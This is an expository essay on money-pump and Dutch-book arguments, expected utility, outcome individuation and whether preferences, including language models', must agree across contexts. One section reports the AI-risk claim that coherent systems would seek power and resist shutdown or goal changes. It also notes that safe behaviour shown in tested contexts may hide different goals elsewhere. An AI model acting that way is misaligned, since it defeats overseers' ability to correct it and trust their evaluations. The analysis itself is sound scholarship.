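# Whether the risk of exploitation forces an agent's preferences to agree across separate contexts

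## Money pumps, Dutch books and the argument for agreement across contexts

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of its best-known arguments is that an agent with conflicting preferences can be exploited. Someone can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Such a series is a money pump. A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have used both to argue that a rational agent's preferences and beliefs must be consistent. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and use these arguments to predict that a sufficiently capable system will pursue the same goal in every situation, because a system that didn't would keep losing things it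 values.

That prediction applies to more cases than the original argument. A person can want one thing at work and another at home for a lifetime without anyone being able to trade one against the other.

### A money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is the standard statement of the argument. It opens with an example set in 1955, involving a corrupt dean, a newly hired professor and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title outweighs the extra $500 each time. But the professor also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the better title.

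The professor starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract back but is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. At each swap, the professor preferred the new contract to the old one by more than the fee. Together, the swaps were a dominated choice, meaning that another available option (keeping A and the $60) was better in one respect and worse in none.

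A professor who knows the dean's plan in advance can escape this version. The last swap would go through, so giving up C for B really means ending with A and a lighter wallet. The professor prefers C, and stops there. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. Moved to the dean's office, his improved pump works like this. The dean first offers to close the matter for $20, with the professor keeping A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if the professor refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. The professor knows all of this and reasons backwards:

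- The final offer would succeed, because the professor prefers C to A.
- Turning down B therefore amounts to choosing C, and the professor prefers B to C, so would take B.
- Refusing to pay at the start therefore amounts to choosing B, and the professor prefers A to B, even A less $20.

So the professor, who is neither ignorant nor hasty, pays $20 to keep a contract that was already in hand. Gustafsson attributes this to the cycle in the professor's preferences.

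### A Dutch book

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who believes some statement S to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. The two numbers sum to 1.02, although exactly one of the statements must be true. By the agent's own probabilities, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if S is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Only one pays out, so the agent loses two cents whether or not S is true.

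In general, if an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the rules and the bets are suitably restricted (to a finite number, for instance). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without the converse, the wish to avoid a guaranteed loss would give an agent little reason to obey the rules, since an agent who obeyed them might still face one.

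Suppose instead that the agent gives rain a probability of 0.51 and dry weather 0.49 at the office, but gives rain 0.49 and dry weather 0.51 at home. Its beliefs are coherent in each place. It loses the two cents only if it buys the rain ticket at the office and the dry-weather ticket at home, and pays for both from the same funds.

### From pumps to expected utility

Money pumps and Dutch books are both used to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory applies to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its core is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences.

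- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble at the same odds between Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and some other gamble between X and Z loses to Y.

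Gustafsson's example of someone who violates the continuity axiom is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, to get the second bar.

When all four axioms hold, as the mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out the result, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome ω, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

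Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

The agent behaves as if it maximizes the probability-weighted average of u. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. This matters for agreement across contexts because a single u covers every outcome, so it fixes how anything the agent might get at work compares with anything it might get at home.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent who violates an axiom can lose money, which the theorem itself does not establish. For each axiom, Gustafsson imagines an otherwise rational agent that violates it and constructs a possible situation in which that agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.

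*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a simple version of the argument for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Holding both preferences violates independence, because the second choice is the first with the chances halved. Suppose a switch selects between the certain $1 million and the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. It starts at $1 million, and a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, the person faces the second choice and pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the coin allows play, the person faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back, having spent two cents to leave it where it began. If the coin rules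 out play, the person has still lost the first penny.

Gustafsson acknowledges weaknesses in the programme. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the exploiter takes a fixed payment in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to hand anything over. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if completeness fails, those arguments are undermined too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls his work the most extensive version of the money-pump arguments, but judges that writers on AI have overrated the strength of such arguments. The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further in the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, denying that any theorem connects avoiding dominated choices with maximizing expected utility.

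### Disagreement and silence

A context here is a kind of situation that the agent can tell apart from others and in which it makes a set of choices, such as being at the office for a person or writing a news article for a language model. An agent's preferences are compartmentalized when they are orderly within each context but do not combine into one ordering across all contexts, either because preferences from different contexts conflict or because they leave some options uncompared.

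*Disagreement* means that the agent's ranking changes with the context, or that its exchange rate does, which is how much of one good it will give up for a unit of another. Yudkowsky gives an example with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. At one market she gives 8 apples for 2 oranges. At another she gives an orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She goes home with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Her trades within each market were not odd, but she valued an orange at four apples or more in the first and at two or less in the second. That difference in rates is enough to cause the loss, without a cycle like the professor's within either market.

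Language models show this kind of disagreement in experiments. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, sometimes with no setting and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order between categories of outcome held up, but exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47 when the setting changed. That is a larger spread than the one that lost Alice fruit. However, the models were only answering questions about hypothetical outcomes and had nothing to lose, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could profit from the disagreement.

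*Silence* means that the agent does not compare options from different contexts at all. Its preferences are then incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are neither ranked nor exactly equal in value. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither. If the two were exactly equal in value to them, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a gap in their preferences rather than indifference. An agent could fully rank its options at work and fully rank its options at home, but have gaps like this between the two sets.

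An agent whose preferences don't rank two options is harder to exploit. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album and later swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and neither swap would go against any preference. But the preferences don't require either swap, and an owner who stops after the first has lost nothing. Gustafsson builds a longer sequence that he thinks does force the loss, given further assumptions about how a cautious agent looks ahead. Alice's rates, by contrast, commit her to the losing trades as soon as she judges each market separately.

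### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting agreement across contexts comes down to four claims.

1. Choices that differ across contexts are inconsistent preferences over the same things.
2. Such inconsistency can be turned into a loss.
3. Adversaries, competition, long projects or training will bring the loss about.
4. The agent, or whatever shapes it, will respond by making the preferences agree.

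All four have to hold, and the classic pumps establish less of this than they seem to.

A person who wants coffee at breakfast and refuses it at midnight is not being inconsistent, because coffee at midnight is a different outcome from coffee at breakfast. But as Gustafsson points out, if outcomes can be described as finely as we like, every sequence of choices counts as consistent and there is nothing left to criticize. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That seems reasonable, but it means we need a view about which differences an agent may rationally care about before we can construct a money pump.

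Inconsistent preferences across two contexts lead to a loss only if a link lets the choices made in each combine into one result. The link could be a trader active in both contexts, a shared budget, or a task that spans them. In Alice's case, it is her basket. For her to lose, she must also keep judging each trade separately even though the results add up, which economists call narrow bracketing.

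Gustafsson's standard statement of the money-pump argument deliberately leaves open whether the loss will ever arrive. He assumes that if a combination of preferences would force an agent into irrational conduct in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational everywhere. He therefore treats the likelihood of meeting a money pump as irrelevant, and he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. Someone forecasting what a machine will be like can't ignore that likelihood, though a philosopher asking what rationality demands can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs may likewise never meet a clever bookmaker, and can decline to bet if it does. Levine offers the kind of premise a forecast needs, but only as a possibility: competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an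 objective.

Even if an agent does face losses, several things must be true for that prospect to change it from within. The researcher Katja Grace lists them in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The agent has to detect the conflict, which may be hidden in the logical relations among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to act on. It has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money must be good because each exchange was good. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences. Developers could alter them instead, but they would presumably push the system towards what they want whether or not exploitation was a worry. Grace concludes that a pressure towards coherence exists, though possibly "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Even an agent that meets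 all her conditions has easier ways to avoid the losses, as Alice could by no longer going to the second market.

### What hangs on it for AI

Yudkowsky applies the reasoning to machines. If people cannot catch a powerful system wasting resources, he argues, it will look to them as if it had a coherent preference ordering. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, writers usually go on to expect that such a system will appear goal-directed, acquire resources and power, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace's explanation of "goal-directed" includes "behaving similarly across situations", which is the same as agreement across contexts.

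A commenter in the online discussion *why can't such a structure be the main determinant* argues that people are incoherent largely because they have different values at different times and in different contexts. On this view, the parts of a person work against one another, leaving all of them worse off, until they coordinate or one part eliminates the rest, and the person comes to behave like a single agent. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* disagrees. It accepts that people avoid dominated choices, but argues that this shapes how their many changeable values turn into decisions without replacing those values with one fixed ranking.

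Whether preferences agree across contexts affects how much testing can show about a system. If capable systems come to have the same preferences everywhere, then a system's behavior in one context is evidence about its preferences in all the others, and a bad goal will be present in every context. Otherwise, a system can behave well in every setting its developers examined and have different preferences in the next. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that, for present models, a safety guarantee obtained under one framing gives limited assurance under another.

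## When a difference between contexts is an inconsistency

The argument that preferences must agree across contexts starts from the premise that an agent that chooses differently in different contexts has inconsistent preferences over the same things. Whether it does depends on what counts as the same thing. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating outcomes, and much of the debate is about an example John Broome published in the early 1990s.

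### Maurice's holiday

Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He chooses home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. Turning them down for Rome seems to him cultured rather than cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, like the professor's over the three contracts, but Maurice doesn't seem irrational.

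The usual repair is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being a coward count as different outcomes. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, so his preferences contain no cycle.

Broome noticed that the same repair would remove the cycle from anyone's preferences. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's cycle disappears too. If we may always split outcomes this way, transitivity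 doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it has to affect how good the outcome is, as cowardice plausibly does. This makes some preferences irrational on their own, whereas followers of David Hume think reason can criticize only combinations of preferences. It is also hard to say which differences are justifiers. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. To decide whether the silliness makes home a different outcome, we would already have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was meant to determine.

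Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, which is close to Broome's rule. He thinks Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that a particular alternative was available.

James Dreier tried to do without an outside standard of what is worth caring about. In his test, Maurice considers whether he would rank staying home, with Rome as the only alternative, above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because offering mountaineering makes it cowardly to stay home, but he can imagine it. If he would rank home higher, his finer ranking is genuine, and otherwise he is inconsistent.

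Filipović objects that Herb can give the matching answer about Fiat. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a case with the opposite problem. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her special reason concerns Rome, where she gets homesick if she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as his, yet she fails the test about home and mountaineering. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but then agents would have to check every such imaginary comparison to show that they were rational.

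Mamou prefers to settle first how a choice should be described. On this view, decision theory assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about, and a separate theory has to determine which description is right. Mamou applies this to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent if people care only about how many live, but not if the difference between being saved and not dying matters to them. Filipović replies that this doesn't rule out Herb's preferences, because he does care which shares are offered together.

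### The context as part of the outcome

Maurice's outcomes depend on what else he could have chosen. An agent whose preferences vary with the context can make a similar defence by treating the context as part of the outcome. Let x be what the agent gets and c the context in which it gets it.

| Model | What has a number | Can the ranking change with the context? | Does the agent compare across contexts? |
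|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) | each outcome | no | yes |
| u(x, c) | each pair of outcome and context | yes | yes |
| a separate u for each context | each outcome, on a different scale in each context | yes | no |

Suppose that u(coffee, breakfast) = 5, u(tea, breakfast) = 3, u(tea, midnight) = 2 and u(coffee, midnight) = 1. The agent drinks coffee at breakfast and tea at midnight. No u(x) would produce both choices, but the agent is fully coherent. Every pair has a number, so the agent can compare any two pairs, and its preferences can't form a cycle. When it faces a gamble, it maximizes

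Σ p(x, c)u(x, c),

where p(x, c) is the probability of getting x in context c. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula with pairs in place of outcomes, so independence and continuity hold as well. To pump this agent, a trader would need a series of trades that each raised u and yet left it lower than at the start. That is impossible as long as the agent judges each trade by where it will finally end up.

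An agent with a separate utility function for each context could make the same choices at breakfast and at midnight, but it has no common scale for comparing gains between them. The zero point and unit of each function are arbitrary, so the functions don't determine whether a gain of two points at breakfast is worth more than one point at midnight. If there is one biscuit left and it would improve either occasion, this agent has no preference about when to eat it.

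Watching an agent in one context at a time won't reveal which of the two it is. Take the separate functions u_c(x), multiply each by any positive number a_c and add any number b_c. The result,

u(x, c) = a_c·u_c(x) + b_c,

is a single function over pairs that produces exactly the same choices inside every context. The added numbers make a difference only when the agent has to give up something in one context to gain something in another, or to choose which context to be in. Different choices in different contexts are therefore no evidence of inconsistency on their own.

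Alice, who lost three apples by trading at two markets, can't easily use this defence. She wanted fruit to take home, and an orange in her basket is the same whichever market it came from. If she had valued having an extra orange at the first market for its own sake, she would have got something she wanted for the three apples.

### Ngo's objection

Someone could still defend Alice by insisting that she did value it. But if c can include the date and every other detail of the situation, any behavior maximizes some u(x, c), because we can assign 1 to whatever the agent picked in each situation and 0 to everything it turned down. Every agent is then coherent, so we can't use coherence to predict how an agent will behave.

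In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this objection to Yudkowsky's claim that strong enough optimization will remove any incoherence that people could spot. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had already replied that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Ngo broadly agrees, and adds that the axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns observed behavior over time. To apply the axioms to observed behavior, we have to specify what counts as an outcome.

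One option is to treat each possible history of the whole universe as an outcome. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, this isn't incoherent, because the traveller may prefer histories that include a round trip, and any other behaviour could be explained in the same way.

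The other option is to treat the state of the world at each instant as an outcome. A coherent agent then acts as if each state s had a value

V(s) = r(s) + max E[V(s′)],

where r(s) is a fixed value for being in that state, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available. Paying to go round in a circle is now incoherent, provided the traveller could have stayed put. But Ngo finds three problems with this option:

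- No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo doesn't put much weight on this, since a highly capable system would have good reason to preserve its utility function.
- It excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that has happened.
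- The traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the journey. No theorem forbids an agent from caring enormously about such details.

Ngo concludes that the claim about coherence has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that people find important, and that the standard arguments don't justify doing so. In a later note, Ngo expressed doubt about these two definitions but stood by the post's overall argument.

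The philosophers' answers to Broome's puzzle can serve as replies. Gustafsson's rule would stop the traveller from appealing to trivial differences, but it concerns what an agent may rationally care about. A machine might care about something else, so the rule is of limited use for forecasting. Mamou's approach is more helpful because it settles what the agent cares about before looking at its choices, so we can test our assumption against them. If we think the traveller enjoys round trips, we should expect them to be willing to buy the whole circuit as a single $150 ticket. If they refuse it but still pay for each leg separately, they don't simply enjoy round trips. We could invent a stranger utility function to fit both facts, but if we have to revise the function after every choice, it only records the choices already made.

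This answers the objection that the argument can never predict anything, but Ngo is right that coherence alone isn't enough to make a prediction. That requires independent evidence about what the agent wants, including which differences between contexts matter to it.

### What a trader can take

A trader doesn't need to accept the agent's description of its options. Filipović argues that money pumps work only on exchangeable goods, and that Maurice remains exploitable even under his finer description. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays to swap it for Rome, then pays again to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers him mountaineering, which makes it cowardly to stay at home, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he had at the start.

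Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice, like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no secret knowledge, and that if consistent preferences have any practical value, they should protect people from such trades.

They do protect him if he looks ahead. Maurice can see that home will become the cowardly option, so he stops at Rome, which he prefers to the mountains. But Gustafsson's pump for people with foresight still gets money out of him. Suppose Maurice is at home and a trader will offer him Rome, and then mountaineering, unless he pays $20. If he turned down every offer, he would be at home as a coward. He would rather pay to avoid the offers, since by his own ranking that gives him the best result he can get.

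In that case there is *extraction*, a net flow of resources to someone else, but Maurice suffers no *loss by the agent's own lights*. An agent suffers such a loss when it gets an outcome that it ranks below another it could have had. Only such a loss gives Maurice a reason to change his preferences, though he might still want to avoid the trader.

### One model, many conversations

Even if the good is the same in both contexts, the choices may not belong to one agent. This is a real question for language models, because a single trained model can hold many separate conversations. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such a model is bound to be exploitable if people question it in separate conversations.

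The argument relies on how these models produce text. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the system either picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein also assumes *semantic coherence*, meaning that the probabilities fit together as the sentences' meanings require. For instance, the probability of "yes" when someone asks whether a claim is true should equal the probability of "no" when someone asks whether it is false.

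Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the system always takes the most probable answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, following P1. But P2 and P3 both give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6, and the system chooses it over P1's 70%. If the system uses these answers as prices for bets that pay $100, it buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the system loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three hypotheses and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly.

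Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. If it chooses between two options at a time, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because the rankings that support each choice have a combined weight of 0.6. These choices form a cycle, as majority votes can even when every voter's ranking is consistent. If the model instead draws each answer at random, two rankings can be enough to make a cycle possible.

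This depends on the model being uncertain. If the model always gives the most probable answer and one hypothesis has more than half the weight, every answer follows that hypothesis and the answers are consistent. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to remain, because training rewards probabilities that match varied human text and penalizes extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but less clearly so for one that developers have trained further to give particular answers. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could also average the hypotheses as the person does. Alternatively, a model could avoid the problem by giving up semantic coherence, for example by adjusting its answer about "A or B" to fit its most likely answers about A and B, though Goldstein expects this to make the model worse at predicting text.

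The obstacle also disappears if all three questions are asked in the same conversation. The model's input then includes its earlier answers of 30% and 40%, and a good enough model will answer 70%. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the *agent of the model*, which would have to be consistent across all conversations, from the *agent of the context*, which exists only within one. ("Context" here means a single conversation, not a kind of situation.) The agent of the context may be coherent even if there is no coherent agent of the model, and different first answers could produce agents with different preferences. Goldstein leaves open whether the agent of the context has coherent preferences or has incoherent ones that its earlier answers override.

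Goldstein's betting prompt gives the player a budget of $1,000, so three separate conversations have three players, each with their own budget. If A is true, the player who bet on A gains $70, the one who bet on B loses $40, and the one who sold the bet on "A or B" loses $70. None of them accepted a guaranteed loss. The combined loss of $40 matters only to someone who adds up the three accounts, such as a company that pays for all three conversations.

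Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that turned against them. By the same reasoning, this would work only if a system's separate conversations drew on shared resources. It would also be harder if the system kept a record of its earlier trades, because it could then take them into account in each new conversation.

### A test

A difference between contexts is an inconsistency that could cost the agent something if it meets three conditions.

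- **The same good.** The agent values the good for what it is, whichever context it comes from. We can often check by offering the good in one context or the other and seeing whether the agent would pay for the difference. Maurice's case was hard because nobody could offer him the comparison that mattered, but people can usually choose between coffee at breakfast and coffee at midnight.
- **Able to move between contexts.** The agent can carry the good, or the money or time that pays for it, from one context to the other.
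- **Counted by the same agent.** Some single agent ranks the combined results of both choices.

A manager who is strict about lateness at work and lenient about it at home is not being inconsistent, because punctuality at a meeting and punctuality at dinner are different goods, and the manager can't exchange one for the other. But the manager's choices about time can be inconsistent. Suppose the manager pays $40 for a taxi that saves an hour of the working day, but won't pay $10 for help that would save an hour of housework. If the manager can leave work as soon as the work is done, and cares only about free time and money, both purchases provide the same hour of free time. Paying for the help instead of the taxi would have left the manager with as much free time and $30 more.

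Inconsistency is harder to judge in a firm. Suppose one department buys laptops for $100 while another sells identical spare ones for $60. The firm loses $40 on every laptop it sells and then buys back. Each department may be consistent and satisfied with its own budget, so only the firm as a whole is inconsistent, and no one has a reason to fix this unless someone is responsible for both budgets. If the buying department needed a security certificate that the spare laptops lacked, the two kinds of laptop would be different goods, and the difference in price would not be an inconsistency.

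Suppose one language model makes purchases for two customers in separate conversations and pays more to save an hour for one than for the other. This difference is not an inconsistency, because the customers have separate money and neither bears the other's costs. If the model were buying for one customer with one budget in both conversations, the difference could cost that customer money. It would be a loss to the model only if the model itself had preferences about the combined result.

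## When two contexts can be traded against each other

A trader can exploit a difference between an agent's preferences in two contexts only if the contexts are linked. An example with two goods, X and Y, shows what kind of link is needed.

### Buying in one context and selling in the other

In context A an agent values one X at 3 Y, and in context B it values one X at 1 Y. A trader buys an X from the agent in B for 1.1 Y, carries it to A and sells it back for 2.9 Y. The agent likes both trades because in B it gets 1.1 Y for something it values at 1 Y, and in A it pays 2.9 Y for something it values at 3 Y. It ends up with its X back and 1.8 Y less. If its rates stay the same, the trader can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of Y.

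Suppose instead that X can't leave B, perhaps because it is a parking space. The trader can still buy it for 1.1 Y but can't sell it in A. Even if the trader already owned a parking space in A and sold that one to the agent for 2.9 Y, the agent wouldn't be worse off by its own rates. It would have paid a net 1.8 Y to swap a space in B for one in A, which it values at 2 Y more than the space in B.

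The result is similar if X can move between contexts but Y can't. Suppose Y is store credit that the agent can spend only in the context where it holds it. After both trades, the agent has as much X as before, 1.1 more Y in B and 2.9 less Y in A. Credit in A and credit in B are now different goods, so we can't subtract one number from the other. The agent will exchange an X for 1 Y in B or for 3 Y in A, and it can carry X between the two contexts, so its rates imply that 1 Y in B is worth 3 Y in A. At those rates, it gained the equivalent of 3.3 Y in A and gave up 2.9. The two trades leave the agent with less of one good and no more of any other only if both goods can move, so that a unit of either is the same to the agent wherever it holds it.

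Many differences between contexts fail this condition. One is the difference that Trhlik and colleagues found in language models, since nobody can trade a life in a news article for a life in a school essay.

Trading also has to be cheap enough. If each trade costs the trader 1 Y, the round trip brings in 1.8 Y and costs 2 Y, so the trader loses 0.2 Y and has no reason to start. Better prices wouldn't help. The trader has to pay at least 1 Y in B and can charge at most 3 Y in A, so if r_A and r_B are the agent's two rates and k is the total cost of a round trip, there is a profit to be made only when

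r_A − r_B > k.

It makes no difference if the agent pays the fees, because it would then want more than 2 Y for its X in B and would pay less than 2 Y for it in A. A small disagreement between contexts can therefore last indefinitely if trading is expensive. (Someone who wanted to hurt the agent could still do so, at a cost of 0.2 Y for every 1.8 Y the agent lost.)

*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) proves a general version of this. Judging choices separately leads to different behavior from judging them together if and only if the person would pay more for some bundle of goods in one choice than in another. When such a bundle exists, someone can sell it to the person at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. Otherwise, the person loses nothing by judging each choice separately.

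### Whether the agent has lost anything

The trader's 1.8 Y is extraction. Whether it is also a loss by the agent's own lights depends on how the agent counts.

Suppose the agent keeps separate accounts for A and B. In A, it gives 2.9 Y for an X that it values there at 3 Y. In B, it gets 1.1 Y for an X that it values there at 1 Y. Each account is up by 0.1 Y at its own rate, so the agent sees two small gains.

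The agent may keep separate accounts merely out of habit. If so, it would want the 1.8 Y back once we showed it its total holdings. It has suffered a loss by its own standards without noticing, much like Alice with her fruit. But another agent might have no ranking of total holdings. It wants the A and B accounts each to do well, and both have done better than they would have without the trader. To this agent, the trader resembles a merchant who makes a profit by buying grain in a town where it is cheap and selling it in a town where it is expensive, which benefits both towns.

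Even the second agent has lost something if it could have moved the goods itself. Sending the X from B to A and 2 Y from A to B would have put each account up by 1 Y instead of 0.1 Y, so dealing with the merchant was a dominated choice even for an agent that never adds its accounts together. Extraction is harmless by the agent's own standards only if the agent has no preference about the total and couldn't have made the transfer without the merchant.

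### One set of preferences, two decisions

So far the agent's rates have differed from one context to the other. But an agent can lose in much the same way while applying a single set of preferences everywhere. Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the experiment about the disease, published the classic example in 1981, and the economists Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, worked out how general it is. Their version puts two decisions in front of a person at the same time and makes clear that the gains and losses will be added together. (The letters now label options, not contexts.)

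- Decision 1: take A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing.
- Decision 2: take C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 per cent chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.50. The odds are the same and each outcome is ten pence better with B and C, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take that pair.

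People choose A and D because they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts. B is worth £2.50 on average, so a person who takes A gives up ten pence to avoid a £10 gamble. C and D both lose £7.50 on average, so a person who takes D accepts a £10 gamble at the same odds and gets nothing in return. This is the same trade as in X and Y, except that the good is safety, which the person buys in one decision and gives away in the other.

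### When the price of a risk changes

Rabin and Weizsäcker show that the example doesn't depend on prospect theory. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Its *risk premium* is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, or how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Let L be any gamble, and let L + d be the same gamble with an amount d added to every payoff. By their Proposition 1, if an agent brackets narrowly and its risk premiums for L and L + d differ by more than some amount δ, there is a pair of independent decisions in which it will choose a combination that is worse by δ than another it could have had.

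Imagine someone who dislikes risk at every level of wealth, but less so when there is more money around. They think a coin toss for £100 or nothing is as good as a sure £40, and a coin toss for £1,100 or £1,000 is as good as a sure £1,048. The average payoffs are £50 and £1,050, so the risk premiums are £10 and £2. We now offer them two choices:

- the toss for £100 or nothing, or a sure £41. They take the £41.
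- the toss for £1,100 or £1,000, or a sure £1,047. They take the toss.

They end up with £1,041 or £1,141, at even odds. Reversing both choices would have given them £1,047 or £1,147, at the same odds. They lost £6 because they paid to avoid the risk where avoiding it was expensive and accepted it where avoiding it was cheap.

The proof follows the same steps. Say L + d has the larger premium. We offer L + d against a sure amount just above its certainty equivalent, and the agent takes the sure amount. We offer L against a sure amount just below its certainty equivalent, and the agent takes the gamble. If we write CE for the certainty equivalent, π for the risk premium and ε for the small margin in each offer, reversing both choices leaves the risk unchanged and adds

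CE(L) − ε + d − (CE(L + d) + ε) = π(L + d) − π(L) − 2ε.

By choosing a small enough ε, we can bring the loss as close as we like to the full difference between the premiums. The argument assumes only that the agent can compare all gambles, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. The agent need not maximize expected utility.

The agents that escape are those whose risk premiums never change when a gamble shifts. Among those that maximize expected utility, this means constant absolute risk aversion, where utility has the form

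u(x) = a − b·exp(−rx),

or is a straight line. Adding d to every payoff multiplies the exponential term by exp(−rd) throughout, which leaves every comparison as it was. Someone with this utility function would pay the same to avoid a £100 coin toss whether they were penniless or a millionaire. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that such a person never chooses a dominated combination of independent gambles, because the best choice in one decision doesn't depend on the risks in the others. They add that few economists think this form fits people best.

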